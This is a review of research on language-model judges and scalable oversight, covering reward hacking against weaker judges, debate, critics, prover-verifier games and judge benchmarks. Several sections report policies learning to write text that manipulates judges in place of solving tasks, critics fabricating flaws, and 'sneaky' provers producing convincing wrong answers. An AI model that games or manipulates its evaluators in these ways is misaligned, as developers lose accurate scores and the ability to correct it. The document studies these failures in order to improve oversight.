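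Several judges can sometimes replace labels altogether. Ameur and colleagues prove that verdicts from three judges determine the true score if all three do better than chance and their errors are independent given the kind of work and whether it succeeded. Two judges are generally not enough. But real judges tend to make the same mistakes, and the three verdicts can't be used to measure how closely their errors are related. In simulations, the average error of the label-free estimate rose from 0.9 to 3.4 points as the judges' errors became more closely related. Human labels for a random 10% of the work kept the average error below 1 point.

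## Training a strong model against a weaker judge

A judge's errors change when a policy trains on the judge's verdicts, so a sample of ground-truth labels can only measure those errors as they were at the time of labelling. Researchers disagree about what determines how fast and how far reward hacking goes.

Wang distinguishes two explanations for reward hacking. The first, the gap account, is that reward hacking depends on how capable the policy is relative to the judge. This account also draws on a model of oversight by Engels and colleagues. The second, the judge account, is that reward hacking depends on how well the judge tells right answers from wrong ones, whatever the policy's ability.

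If the gap account is right, a developer has to keep replacing the judge as policies improve, even if the judge is accurate today. If the judge account is right, an accurate judge could train a model stronger than itself, and a poor judge would be unsafe even for a weaker model.

### Early measurements with reward models

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied reward models, which output a single score instead of a written verdict. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human preferences and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices. They then trained policies on the smaller models' scores. The large model's score, which they treated as the true reward, first rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

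For reinforcement learning, the true reward fitted the formula

true reward = d × (α − β ln d),

where d measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point (the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions). The constant α reflects the early benefit of training and β the rate at which exploitation erodes it. Larger reward models had about the same α but a smaller β. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the true reward peaks at 1.36 when d is 2.7. With β = 0.4, it peaks at 1.79 when d is 4.5, so a better reward model allows more training and a better final policy.

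The size of the policy mattered much less. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance, with almost the same difference between judged and true rewards. Gao and colleagues had expected the larger policy to exploit the reward model faster, as the gap account predicts. But they tested only two policy sizes and warned that more capable models might learn to manipulate a reward model in ways theirs could not.

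### A policy that overtakes its judge

In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy was trained on maths problems similar to those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. The Flash Lite judge read each solution without a reference answer and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The policy's reward was the share of favourable votes. The researchers had an answer key but used it only for measurement.

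Training on the judge's verdicts raised the policy's accuracy on held-out problems to a peak of 72.6%, about 6 points above the judge's 66.7%. Training against a weaker judge can therefore make a model more accurate than the judge, at least for a while. After the peak, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. The Matthews correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth declined steadily.

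A developer without an answer key would have seen only the rising reward and not known when to stop training. When the researchers used the true answers as the reward, accuracy peaked at 77.3%.

The policy had learned to write text that influenced the judge instead of solving the problem. One such tactic appeared in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

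Persuasion also seems to carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill. Policies trained on true answers earned much more reward on the training problems than on held-out ones. This gap was smaller for policies rewarded by the judge, and the two gaps differed even more when the researchers used only a fifth of the training data. Kenton and colleagues suggest that exploiting a judge's weakness may work on almost any problem, whereas a mathematical technique helps with only some. If so, a few problems on which the judge is easy to fool could teach a policy habits that it uses everywhere.

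The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The policy exploited this judge faster. Kenton and colleagues write that reward hacking "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". But weakening the judge both lowered its skill and put it further behind the policy, so this experiment cannot show which change caused the faster exploitation.

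In a blog post about the work, Kenton and colleagues propose a more pessimistic hypothesis. They suggest that strong enough training will find flaws in any fixed judge, however intelligent, unless something in the training process prevents it, so a better judge would only delay the problem.

### Training a critic alongside the policy

Kenton and colleagues tried to prevent it with debate. The policy writes a solution, then acts as a critic and argues that the solution is wrong. The judge reads both before voting. If six of the eight votes favour the solution, the policy gets a reward of 0.75 as solver and 0.25 as critic. The critic's only purpose is to improve the training signal, so the developer doesn't need it after training.

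With debate, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the judge alone and 77.3% with true answers, so debate closed 45% of the gap. Accuracy also stayed near its peak instead of collapsing, and the judge's correlation with the truth remained stable for much longer. The researchers consider this stability more important than the 2-point gain, because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when it is best to stop training.

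The critic had a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and lost reward if it went over. In preliminary runs without a limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's preference for long text. Kenton and colleagues report that the policy's accuracy then collapsed. They think a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain it. However, a critic limited to 100 words may be unable to explain a subtle error.

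Even with a limit, the critic did not behave as the researchers had hoped. It pointed out real gaps in the solutions, but also quibbled about the wording of problems and used emphatic formatting. With the weakened judge, it often made up errors. Letting the solver reply in that case raised accuracy almost to the level of debate with the normal judge, though a reply made no difference when the normal judge was used.

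Other remedies did worse. When the judge compared two solutions instead of grading one, the policy exploited it faster, because the judge's preferences depended on more than correctness. Asking the policy for short numbered steps, which should be easier to check, lowered its peak accuracy and made accuracy fall faster afterward. Preliminary runs with a critic that was not trained performed about as well as the judge alone, or worse.

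In another test, the researchers kept the solver fixed and used the answer key to train the critic. The critic soon learned to classify solutions as right or wrong, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the correct verdict. Apparently it could classify solutions better than it could convince the judge, which may partly explain why debate did not match training on true answers.

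The comparison also rests on few training runs. Kenton and colleagues pooled three runs without debate and four with it, and trained on true answers only once. They put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.9%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent. The debate runs also used a quarter of the learning rate and devoted only about half of each batch to solutions, so some of the judge's apparent stability may come from slower training. The researchers measured only whether final answers to maths problems were correct, and they expect persuasive errors to be harder to detect on subjective tasks.

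### When the critic exploits the judge

Debate does not always stop a model from exploiting the judge. Kenton and colleagues compare their results with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), who trained a Qwen3-30B model on easier maths problems with a weaker judge. The solver's accuracy rose there too, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and reward hacking worsened during training.

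A policy can improve while its judge deteriorates, possibly because training often rewards an answer for doing better than other answers to the same question. Suppose the judge at first accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, and an aggressive critic lowers these rates to 40% and 10%. If 80% of answers are correct, the judge's rate of agreement with the ground truth falls from 86% to 50%. But a correct answer is now four times as likely to be accepted as a wrong one, so the policy still benefits from solving the problem. Such a judge can be useful for training, but its scores would be very misleading.

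Kenton and colleagues attribute some of the difference between the two studies to the choice of problems. The Qwen3 model could already solve most of its problems before training, and they think this is why Wells and colleagues limited how long it could reason. The Gemini policy could still improve a lot as both a solver and a critic. The word limit on the Gemini critic may be another reason for the difference, since Kenton and colleagues' early runs without it had the same kind of failure.

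Without training, debate seems to help only under narrower conditions. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at classifying answers.

### Twelve pairings of policy and judge

An experiment has to vary the policy as well as the judge to separate the judge's skill from the capability gap. Wang trained two small policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school maths problems. They initially solved 33% and 61% of the test problems. They trained against eight judges from four model families, in 12 pairings with two to four runs each. The judges saw no reference answer and did not reason before replying.

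Wang measured reward hacking with the fooled fraction, the rise in the share of wrong answers the judge accepts divided by the largest possible rise. When the larger policy trained against a judge with 7 billion parameters, that share rose from 22% to 54%. The rise was 32 points out of a possible 78, a fooled fraction of 0.41.

The judges' acceptance rate for held-out answers rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it, but average accuracy rose by no more than 4 points in any pairing. With the smaller policy and a 3-billion-parameter judge, acceptance rose from 57% to 91% while accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. Training on true answers raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5.4 points, so the judge was limiting that policy's improvement. The smaller policy showed no clear gain even when trained on true answers.

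The policies exploited more skilled judges less than weaker ones. The rank correlation between the judge's AUC before training and the final fooled fraction was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. The fooled fraction's correlation with the capability gap was weaker, at −0.30, and could have been due to chance.

Wang had also planned two comparisons in which the accounts predict different results. All four pairings in the table use Qwen2.5 models. The gap is again the judge's lead in log-odds, so the gap account predicts slower and shallower hacking where the lead is larger.

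| Comparison | Policy | Judge | Judge's lead | Judge's AUC | Steps to a fooled fraction of 0.5 | Final fooled fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5B | 3B | 2.40 | 0.844 | 26 | 0.82 |
| First | 1.5B | 7B | 1.49 | 0.873 | 90 | 0.41 |
| Second | 0.5B | 1.5B | 1.76 | 0.740 | 19 | 0.98 |
| Second | 1.5B | 3B | 0.99 | 0.808 | 37 | 0.65 |

Both comparisons were evidence against the gap account. In the first, the judge with the larger lead failed 3.5 times sooner and twice as badly. In both, the judge with the higher AUC lasted longer, as the judge account predicts.

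A judge's resistance varied with its model family as well as its size. Among judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters facing the smaller policy, the final fooled fraction was 0.37 for Qwen2.5, 0.67 for Llama 3.1 and 0.85 for OLMo 2. Within each family, the larger judge did better.

### Why the dispute remains open

Wang's experiment provides little evidence about judges weaker than the policy, because nearly all of its judges were at least as strong as the policy. The one judge with fewer parameters than its policy solved almost as many problems as the policy did, and it came from a different model family. There was also almost no room to observe an effect, because the fooled fraction had already reached 0.965 out of 1 in the pairing Wang used for comparison. With the smaller judge, the fraction ended at 0.980 and took 18 steps to reach 0.3, compared with 17 in the other pairing.

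Twelve pairings are also too few to separate the two explanations statistically. The judge's AUC is part of Wang's formula for the gap, so with only two policies, the gap and the judge's skill contain much of the same information. Wang reports that the difference between the two measures' correlations with the fooled fraction could be zero.

A judge's AUC also seems to depend on which policy it grades. Four of Wang's judges graded both policies, and all four had a lower AUC on the larger policy's answers. The smallest Qwen2.5 judge had an AUC of 0.740 on the smaller policy and 0.677 on the larger. In the 15-model experiment in *Variation in Verification*, judges similarly rejected fewer of a strong model's wrong answers. A widening gap may therefore lower the judge's measured skill, in which case both accounts would be partly right.

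Direct comparisons of policy size give mixed results. In Wang's data, the larger policy reached a slightly higher fooled fraction than the smaller one under one of the four shared judges and a lower fraction under the other three. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) instead found a pattern that fits the gap account. With a fixed judge that reasoned before scoring, an 8-billion-parameter policy reached the highest peak but began to decline after about 130 training steps. A 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 320, and two smaller policies peaked near the end of the recorded training. With a judge that gave only an answer, larger policies scored higher and none declined early.

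According to the paper, these curves do not identify the cause. A larger policy may exploit the judge sooner, or it may learn everything faster, including what is useful in the judge's feedback. The quality scores also came from another learned model, not from people.

A better test would use several judges from one family, all clearly weaker than their policies, and vary both the judge and the policy. It would also record how many problems each judge can solve, which Wang did for only two judges. Until then, the evidence favours the judge's skill as the main influence where the judge is at least as strong as the policy. Where the judge is weaker, Kenton and colleagues show that serious reward hacking occurs, but not how much of it is caused by the gap between judge and policy.

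### Stronger judges are not immune

A policy can exploit its judge even when it is no stronger than the judge. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) trained models on their own verdicts about their answers to school maths problems. The answers had to follow a format that suppressed reasoning, so a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model got only about 20% right, although it could solve most of the same problems when it worked them out as a judge. Training raised the share of its own answers that it approved from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%.

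The wrong answers also convinced other judges, so they evidently did not depend on the quirks of a single judge. A Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters accepted 57% of the wrong answers the policy gave before training and 77% of those it gave afterwards. When judges from three model families all had to agree to accept an answer, the share of wrong answers accepted still rose from 44% to 55%.

Making the judge commit to its own answer before using the proposed one cut the share of wrong answers it accepted to 1.2%, from 72% when the prompt only told it to recompute the answer. When this method supplied the training reward, the judge accepted no wrong answers.

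The remedy depends on the judge being able to solve the problems. By Zhou's calculation, a judge that commits to its own answer first accepts wrong answers no more often than it gets the problems wrong itself, which was about 7% of the time here. A weaker judge would often grade against a wrong answer. Training would then hold the policy near the judge's level, whereas Kenton and colleagues' policy rose about 6 points above its judge before the decline began.

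Zhou also shows that the judge's bias cannot exceed the share of answers the policy gets wrong. When a 4-billion-parameter policy could reason and solved 84% of the problems, training produced a bias of only 9 points. A more accurate policy therefore leaves less room for inflated scores, but the bias can still be large on hard tasks, where even strong models make many errors.

Overall accuracy is also an imperfect guide to how well a judge resists exploitation. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) found that the error a policy exploits first depends on how often the policy makes it and how often the judge accepts it. They also found that policies exploited one judge more often than they exploited the less accurate model it was trained from.

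### Judges that reason before they score

A judge can become more skilled without becoming larger if it reasons before giving a score. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether such reasoning prevents reward hacking on general user requests, which have no answer key. They used a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as a gold-standard judge and trained smaller judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, on its scores. They then trained policies on the smaller judges' verdicts and had gpt-oss-120b grade those policies.

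Every policy trained against a non-reasoning judge ended up exploiting it. Most eventually received the highest possible score from their own judge, while their scores from the gold-standard judge fell. Larger judges raised the peak gold-standard score and delayed the decline, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments, but did not prevent it.

Policies trained against reasoning judges kept improving, according to the gold-standard judge. The table compares several judges. Agreement is measured against the gold-standard judge on a fixed test set and corrected for chance, with 100 meaning perfect agreement.

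| Judge | Agreement | Policy's later scores from the gold-standard judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with marking criteria for each request | 89.7 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning, trained only on scores | 86.0 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning, also trained on the gold-standard judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Rose |
| 8B, reasoning, also trained on the gold-standard judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Rose |

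Agreement with the gold standard on the fixed test set did not predict the result of training. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed less often than the 14-billion-parameter judge, yet policies trained against it got far higher gold-standard scores. A developer who chose a judge by its test-set agreement could easily have picked one that was worse for training.

But the high scores were misleading. Liu and colleagues inspected more than 100 outputs from one of these policies, based on Llama 3.1 8B, and found that in every one the policy had written text designed to manipulate the judge instead of doing what the user asked. The manipulation worked even on the gold-standard judge, a much more capable model than the policy. Adding a warning about this pattern to the judge's instructions did not help.

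The same policy also scored 89.6% on the creative writing portion of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark with a different judge, GPT-4.1. Gemini 2.5, a leading model at the time, scored 85.2%, so a leaderboard would have ranked it below a small, unhelpful model. Policies based on two other models did not reach the same level, so the outcome depends partly on the starting model.

This result complicates a plan that Kenton and colleagues suggest for tasks without answer keys, which is to train with a small policy and judge and use a more powerful judge, kept out of training, as a substitute for ground truth. This check would have caught the policies trained against judges without reasoning, because their gold-standard scores fell, but it would have missed the Llama policy's manipulation, which people found only by reading the model's output.

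## Whether debate and critiques help a weaker judge

A judge can also get help without training, by reading the stronger model's arguments before giving a verdict. This has worked when the arguments contained evidence that the judge lacked, or when a critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In most other tests, the judge did about as well without the arguments.

### Four arrangements

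Researchers compare a judge working alone with three kinds of help.

| Arrangement | What the judge reads | Why it might help | How it might mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | The question and the proposed answers | Nobody is trying to persuade the judge | The judge misses whatever it cannot work out itself |
| One adviser, or "consultancy" | A case for one answer, often with replies to the judge's questions | The adviser can explain what the judge would miss | An adviser with a wrong answer can leave out the evidence against it |
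| Two debaters | A case for each of two answers | Each debater gains by exposing the other's errors | The better arguer may be on the wrong side |
| A critic | One answer and comments on it | The critic can point to a specific flaw to check | The critic may invent flaws or miss real ones |

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate for tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. OpenAI hoped that debaters would narrow a dispute to simpler and simpler claims until they reached one the judge could settle. Suppose a model claims that 1,024 numbers add up to a certain total, and the judge has time to look up only one of them. An opponent asks the model for the total of each half. If the overall total is wrong, either the two new totals don't add up to it or at least one of them is wrong, and the opponent picks a wrong one and repeats the question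 for that half. After ten such steps a single number is left, and the judge looks it up.

Irving and colleagues argue, by analogy with complexity theory, that debate with optimal play could answer any question in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and, most computer scientists believe, much harder problems. But in most experiments the judge reads a free-form debate, and the debaters don't have to end on a claim the judge can check.

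Comparing debate with a single adviser also needs care, because experimenters usually assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time, so a judge that always believed the adviser would score 50%. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael points out that the AI judge in one earlier study believed the adviser about 90% of the time. Debate can easily beat a judge that trusts the adviser so often, so a harder test is whether debate beats the judge working alone.

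### Debates about a story the judge has not read

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, made the judge weaker by hiding information from it. The questions were about science-fiction stories of around 7,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which only the debaters could read. One debater argued for the correct answer and the other for the most tempting wrong one. They could quote the story, and a program marked the genuine quotes for the judge.

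| Arrangement | AI judge's accuracy | Human judges' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, without the story | 48% | 60% |
| One adviser | 54% | 78% |
| Two debaters | 76% | 88% |

An AI judge that could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate recovered well over half of the accuracy the judge lost by not reading it. The strongest judge was GPT-4 Turbo, the same model as the debaters, so the debaters' only advantage over it was access to the story.

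The human judges' mistakes suggest that debate worked mainly by bringing out the relevant passages. With a single adviser, 74% of mistakes happened because the judge failed to extract the key evidence from an adviser with the wrong answer. In 67% of the mistakes after a debate, the debater with the correct answer had chosen its quotes badly.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) supports the same conclusion. When two advisers argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's arguments, the judge was right 77% of the time, almost as often as after a debate. The judge needed arguments for both sides, but rebuttals added little, either because the debaters wrote poor ones or because the judge could not use them.

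### When nothing is hidden

Khan and colleagues found no such benefit when the judge had the same information as the debaters. With GPT-4 in every role, debate did worse than the best single-model method on nine of ten benchmarks. Debate also did not help when Claude 2, a weaker model, judged debates between GPT-4 models. The researchers suspected that Claude 2 was too poor at weighing arguments.

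In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) ran a much broader test, with 128 questions from each of nine tasks. In three tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. In the other six, which included maths, logic, graduate-level science and one task with images, the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters, and four models judged. The table compares debate with the judge answering alone.

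| Judge | Article hidden from the judge | Nothing hidden, text only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, same model as the debaters | Better | Worse |

GPT-3.5's gain on the tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge is weak evidence, because a p-value of 0.037 is not very surprising among this many comparisons. Debate made no clear difference on the image task. It beat a single adviser on every kind of task, but the adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time.

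Even when debate helped, all four judges, including Gemma 7B, the weakest, were most accurate when they read the article themselves. Debate was a substitute for information that the judge could have used directly.

Several changes to the debates, including adding rounds and selecting the most persuasive of several drafts, made little difference. Asking the judge to reason before answering either had no clear effect or made it less accurate. The researchers suggest that weak judges followed their own reasoning over the debaters' better arguments, much as judges tend to grade against their own answers. They also suspect that these models were trained to answer questions, not to judge debates, so a judge with some practice might benefit more.

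### A critic that is better than the judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found clear gains from debate when no information was hidden from the judge. A model wrote an answer, and a second copy of the same model, acting as critic, said whether it agreed. A weaker judge then decided whether the answer was correct. The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must infer a rule from example grids and apply it to a new grid.

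The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, the average of the F1 score for correct answers and the F1 score for wrong ones. In the table, the capability gap is the difference between the two solving accuracies. The last column shows how much macro-F1 changed when the judge saw the critic's opening position as well as the answer.

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Stronger model solves | Judge solves | Change with a critic |
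|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +18.5 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +17.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, gpt-oss-20b | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | −1.6 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | +2.3 (not significant) |

The gap in solving accuracy does not explain which judges benefited. The gap was about 9 points for both the larger Qwen pair, where the critic helped a lot, and the gpt-oss pair, where it did not help.

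In the three pairs that benefited, the critic was clearly better than the judge alone at classifying answers as right or wrong. In the other two, critic and judge were about equally good at this. The stronger model was more accurate at checking answers (76% to 91%) than at solving problems (60% to 74%) in all five pairs, so this difference alone was not enough for a pair to benefit.

The judge also had to check what the critic said. The researchers reviewed samples of the judges' correct verdicts for signs that the judge had worked through the problem itself. In the pairs that benefited, it had done so in at least 78% of the sampled verdicts. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. With a critic, it started to summarise the argument instead of testing it. Two of the five pairs met neither condition and the other three met both, so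 the results cannot show whether either condition would be enough on its own.

The critic corrected different faults in different judges. It made the Qwen3.5-35B judge 35 percentage points less likely to accept a wrong answer, and had almost no effect on how often it accepted correct ones. Claude Opus 4.5 had been rejecting too many correct answers. With a critic, it accepted correct answers 33 points more often, but it also accepted wrong ones about 9 points more often.

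Some of the critic's apparent benefit for the larger Qwen pair came from a poor judge prompt. Without a critic, the Qwen3.5-35B judge scored 0.66. Removing instructions to be sceptical and construct its own checks raised this to 0.75, and replacing it with the larger Qwen3.5-122B under the original prompt raised it to 0.80. With a critic, the score was about 0.85 in every case. The critic still helped, but using the stronger judge alone gave most of the same improvement.

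In the three pairs that benefited, the judge's score with a critic was within 3 points of the critic's own score. A developer who trusted the critic could therefore have used its verdicts directly. The reason to keep a weaker judge is that the stronger model might be dishonest. This experiment did not test that case, because the critic was free to agree with the answer and had no incentive to mislead.

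One critique was enough, since adding rebuttals changed at most 6% of verdicts in these pairs and had no measurable effect on accuracy. Rebuttals may matter more in training, as they did for the weakened judge in the 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues. Adding a second adviser that defended its own separate answer did not help either. It supplied only more advocacy, whereas the second adviser in the story experiments had supplied the evidence for the other side.

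Faulty answer keys can make debate look worse than it is. In earlier experiments by the same group on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, judges seemed to accept 90% of wrong answers after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the answer. The researchers traced this to errors in the benchmark and later flagged problems in 57% of its tasks. One task was to generate a series of dates that included the first and last days. From 1 to 10 January there are ten such dates, but the correct answer according to the test was nine. Both debaters wrote programs that gave ten, and the judge accepted them, which was scored as an error.

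### Using the verdicts to choose an answer

A more accurate judge is useful to a developer mainly if its verdicts lead to better answers. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested this with best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and the judge picks one. Selecting from more answers puts more pressure on the judge, somewhat as training does, but doesn't change the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 answers to each question, 50 critiques of each answer and 20 rebuttals of each critique. Qwen3.6-35B, a smaller model, scored the exchanges.

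On ten programming problems, selecting answers by the judge's opinion without a critic lowered accuracy as the number of candidate answers rose, even though the judge approved of the selected answers more often. Adding a critic reversed the decline, and a rebuttal raised accuracy further. On grid puzzles, selection without a critic raised accuracy by about 20 points. On formal proofs, a critic helped but a rebuttal lowered accuracy, and letting the model think for longer before answering worked better than debate.

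Selecting the most damaging critiques instead of using typical ones made no significant difference overall. It helped on five of the ten programming problems, where the best critiques found an input that made the program fail. On another problem, even the best critic could not find such an input, and stronger selection made the results worse because it could only make the critiques more persuasive.

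The experiment covered only 28 questions, because generating the arguments cost about $500 per question. Most were questions Claude often got wrong, although the pattern was similar on 30 randomly chosen questions. The models also argued without reasoning privately first, so critics sometimes listed several false flaws before a real one, which probably made the judge distrust them.

### Solutions written for a weaker checker

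Another way to help the judge is to train the stronger model to write solutions that are easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this with models from the GPT-4 family on primary-school maths problems.

When a model was trained only to get the right answers, its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, included several ways to solve each problem, and eventually became almost unreadable. People given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging whether it was correct.

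The researchers then added a small verifier, trained with about a thousandth of the stronger model's computing power, and repeated two steps over several rounds:

1. The verifier learns from known answers to score correct solutions above wrong ones.
2. The stronger model, called the prover, learns two roles. In its helpful role it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in its "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that do.

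The next verifier also trains on the sneaky solutions, so it learns from the errors that fooled the last one. Over the rounds, the prover needed more training to find convincing wrong solutions, and their flaws became subtler. The helpful solutions became more accurate, and by the end people could check them about as well as the solutions the model wrote before training.

However, the helpful prover solved fewer problems than the model trained only to give right answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax". They suggest that a model might avoid it by working out the answer by any method and then writing a separate justification for the checker.

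The method also worked only within a range of capability gaps. Verifiers with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power gave similar results. When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to follow. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to follow, perhaps because the sneaky prover could predict the mistakes of a verifier so similar to it. The researchers could not rule out that poorly chosen training settings caused both failures, but they suspect that the verifier's size itself matters.

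The verifier depended on known answers, so the method is limited to problems that have them and to whatever skill carries over to other problems. Simply asking for short numbered steps did not help in Kenton and colleagues' 2026 training experiment, but their judge was not updated during training and had not practiced against misleading solutions.

### When a persuasive model is wrong

The gains in the story experiments came from new information, while the gains in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* came from the critic being better at spotting errors. Neither protects a judge from a stronger model that argues well for a wrong answer.

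Khan and colleagues tested this risk by generating up to 32 drafts of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most persuasive. More persuasive models made the judge more accurate in debates, because selection helped the side with the correct answer more, but less accurate with a single adviser, because selection helped wrong advisers more. The results seem to have differed because debaters faced an opponent who could produce contrary evidence.

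The judge was most accurate when it saw only quotes that the program had checked, less accurate when it also saw arguments, and least accurate when it saw arguments alone. The arguments around the quotes made it easier for the side with the wrong answer to mislead the judge. Maths and code often have an equivalent of a checked quote, such as a calculation the judge can repeat, but advice and essays usually do not.

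In a more realistic setup, the adviser chooses which answer to defend. In the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, the adviser chose correctly on 84% of the text questions where nothing was hidden from the judge. Judges mostly agreed with the adviser whether it was right or wrong. Adding an opponent made judges much better at rejecting the adviser's wrong answers but somewhat worse at accepting its correct ones.

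This improvement may not show up in overall accuracy. Suppose the adviser is right on 84 of 100 questions, and the judge accepts 95% of its correct answers and rejects 15% of its wrong ones. When an opponent argues against the adviser, the judge accepts 88% of the correct answers and rejects 50% of the wrong ones. The judge is right about 82% of the time in both cases, but Youden's index rises from 0.10 to 0.38. A developer who wanted to catch the stronger model's mistakes would much prefer the debate.

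A critic can also persuade the judge of the truth with a false argument. In one of Arcadia Alignment's programming problems, a walker starts at the centre of a star-shaped network and moves at random, and the program has to calculate how many steps it takes on average to visit every point. Claude used a formula it had guessed from a single example. For a star with two arms of one step each, the formula gives 6, but the correct answer is 5. In one critique, the critic also calculated 6, and the judge put the chance that the program was right at 59%. In another, the critic wrongly calculated 4 and presented this as a counterexample, and the judge put the chance at zero.

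Both critiques were wrong. The walker takes one step to reach the first end and four more on average to reach the other, so the answer is 5. The judge was right to reject the formula, but it did so only because it accepted a miscalculation. A false counterexample might just as easily have led it to reject a correct program.

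## Whether judges keep pace across model generations

If a developer replaces the judge with each new generation of models, each new judge only has to be about as accurate on the new models' answers as the old judge was on the old models' answers. In an experiment with contest maths, new judges met this standard because the researchers could retrain them with an answer key. Research proposals have no answer key, and the leading models of mid-2026 agreed with experts on them only slightly more often than chance.

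### Three ways to measure progress

Testers can update the judge, the evaluated models or both, and each choice supports a different claim.

| What changes | What stays the same | Claim that a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | The test, with older models' answers | Judges are getting better at catching mistakes of a known kind |
| The evaluated models | The judge | A judge can stay in use after newer models appear |
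| Both | The kind of task | Judges keep pace |

Suppose last year's judge gives the right verdict on 80% of last year's answers and 70% of this year's, and this year's judge gives the right verdict on 90% of last year's answers. These figures don't determine how well this year's judge does on this year's answers. If the 10-point gain from the newer judge and the 10-point loss from the newer answers cancel out, it scores 80%. If the newer judge improved only at catching mistakes that new models no longer make, it may score 70%.

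### New judges on an old test

JudgeBench is a widely used fixed test of judges. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *JudgeBench*, built it from 350 pairs of answers, each with one correct answer and one wrong one. They made the pairs in four steps:

1. They took hard questions with answer keys or test programs: college-level exam questions from MMLU-Pro, reasoning puzzles, contest maths and coding problems.
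2. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and the key or program graded every answer.
3. They kept only the questions that GPT-4o got right at least once and wrong at least once, and paired a right answer with a wrong one.
4. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers again, and the researchers dropped those on which it disagreed with the automatic check. These were usually correct answers in an unexpected format.

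One pair concerns the capacity of a noisy communication channel. The total output power, signal plus noise, can be at most 2, and the noise power is 1. That leaves at most 1 for the signal, so the capacity is ½ log₂(1 + 1) = 0.5 bits. The wrong answer uses 2 as the signal power and gets ½ log₂(1 + 2) = 0.79 bits. Both answers use the right formula, so a judge has to notice that the limit applies to the signal and noise together.

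The same model wrote both answers, so a judge cannot pick the right one by recognising the better model's style or by preferring its own writing. Each judge sees every pair twice, with the order swapped. It gets credit if it chooses the correct answer both times, or if it chooses it once and declares a tie the other time.

Many strong models of 2024, including GPT-4o, did only slightly better than guessing on Tan and colleagues' response pairs, but two features of the design make that result look worse than it was. First, judges see each pair in both orders and get no credit if they choose the first response both times. A judge that knew the right answer to half the pairs and always chose the first response on the rest would therefore score 50%, although it would be right in 75% of single trials. Second, the pairs come from questions that GPT-4o could not answer reliably. Tan and colleagues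 chose them on the assumption that a model that struggles to answer a question will also struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, and they acknowledge that the set may be unusually hard for GPT-4o.

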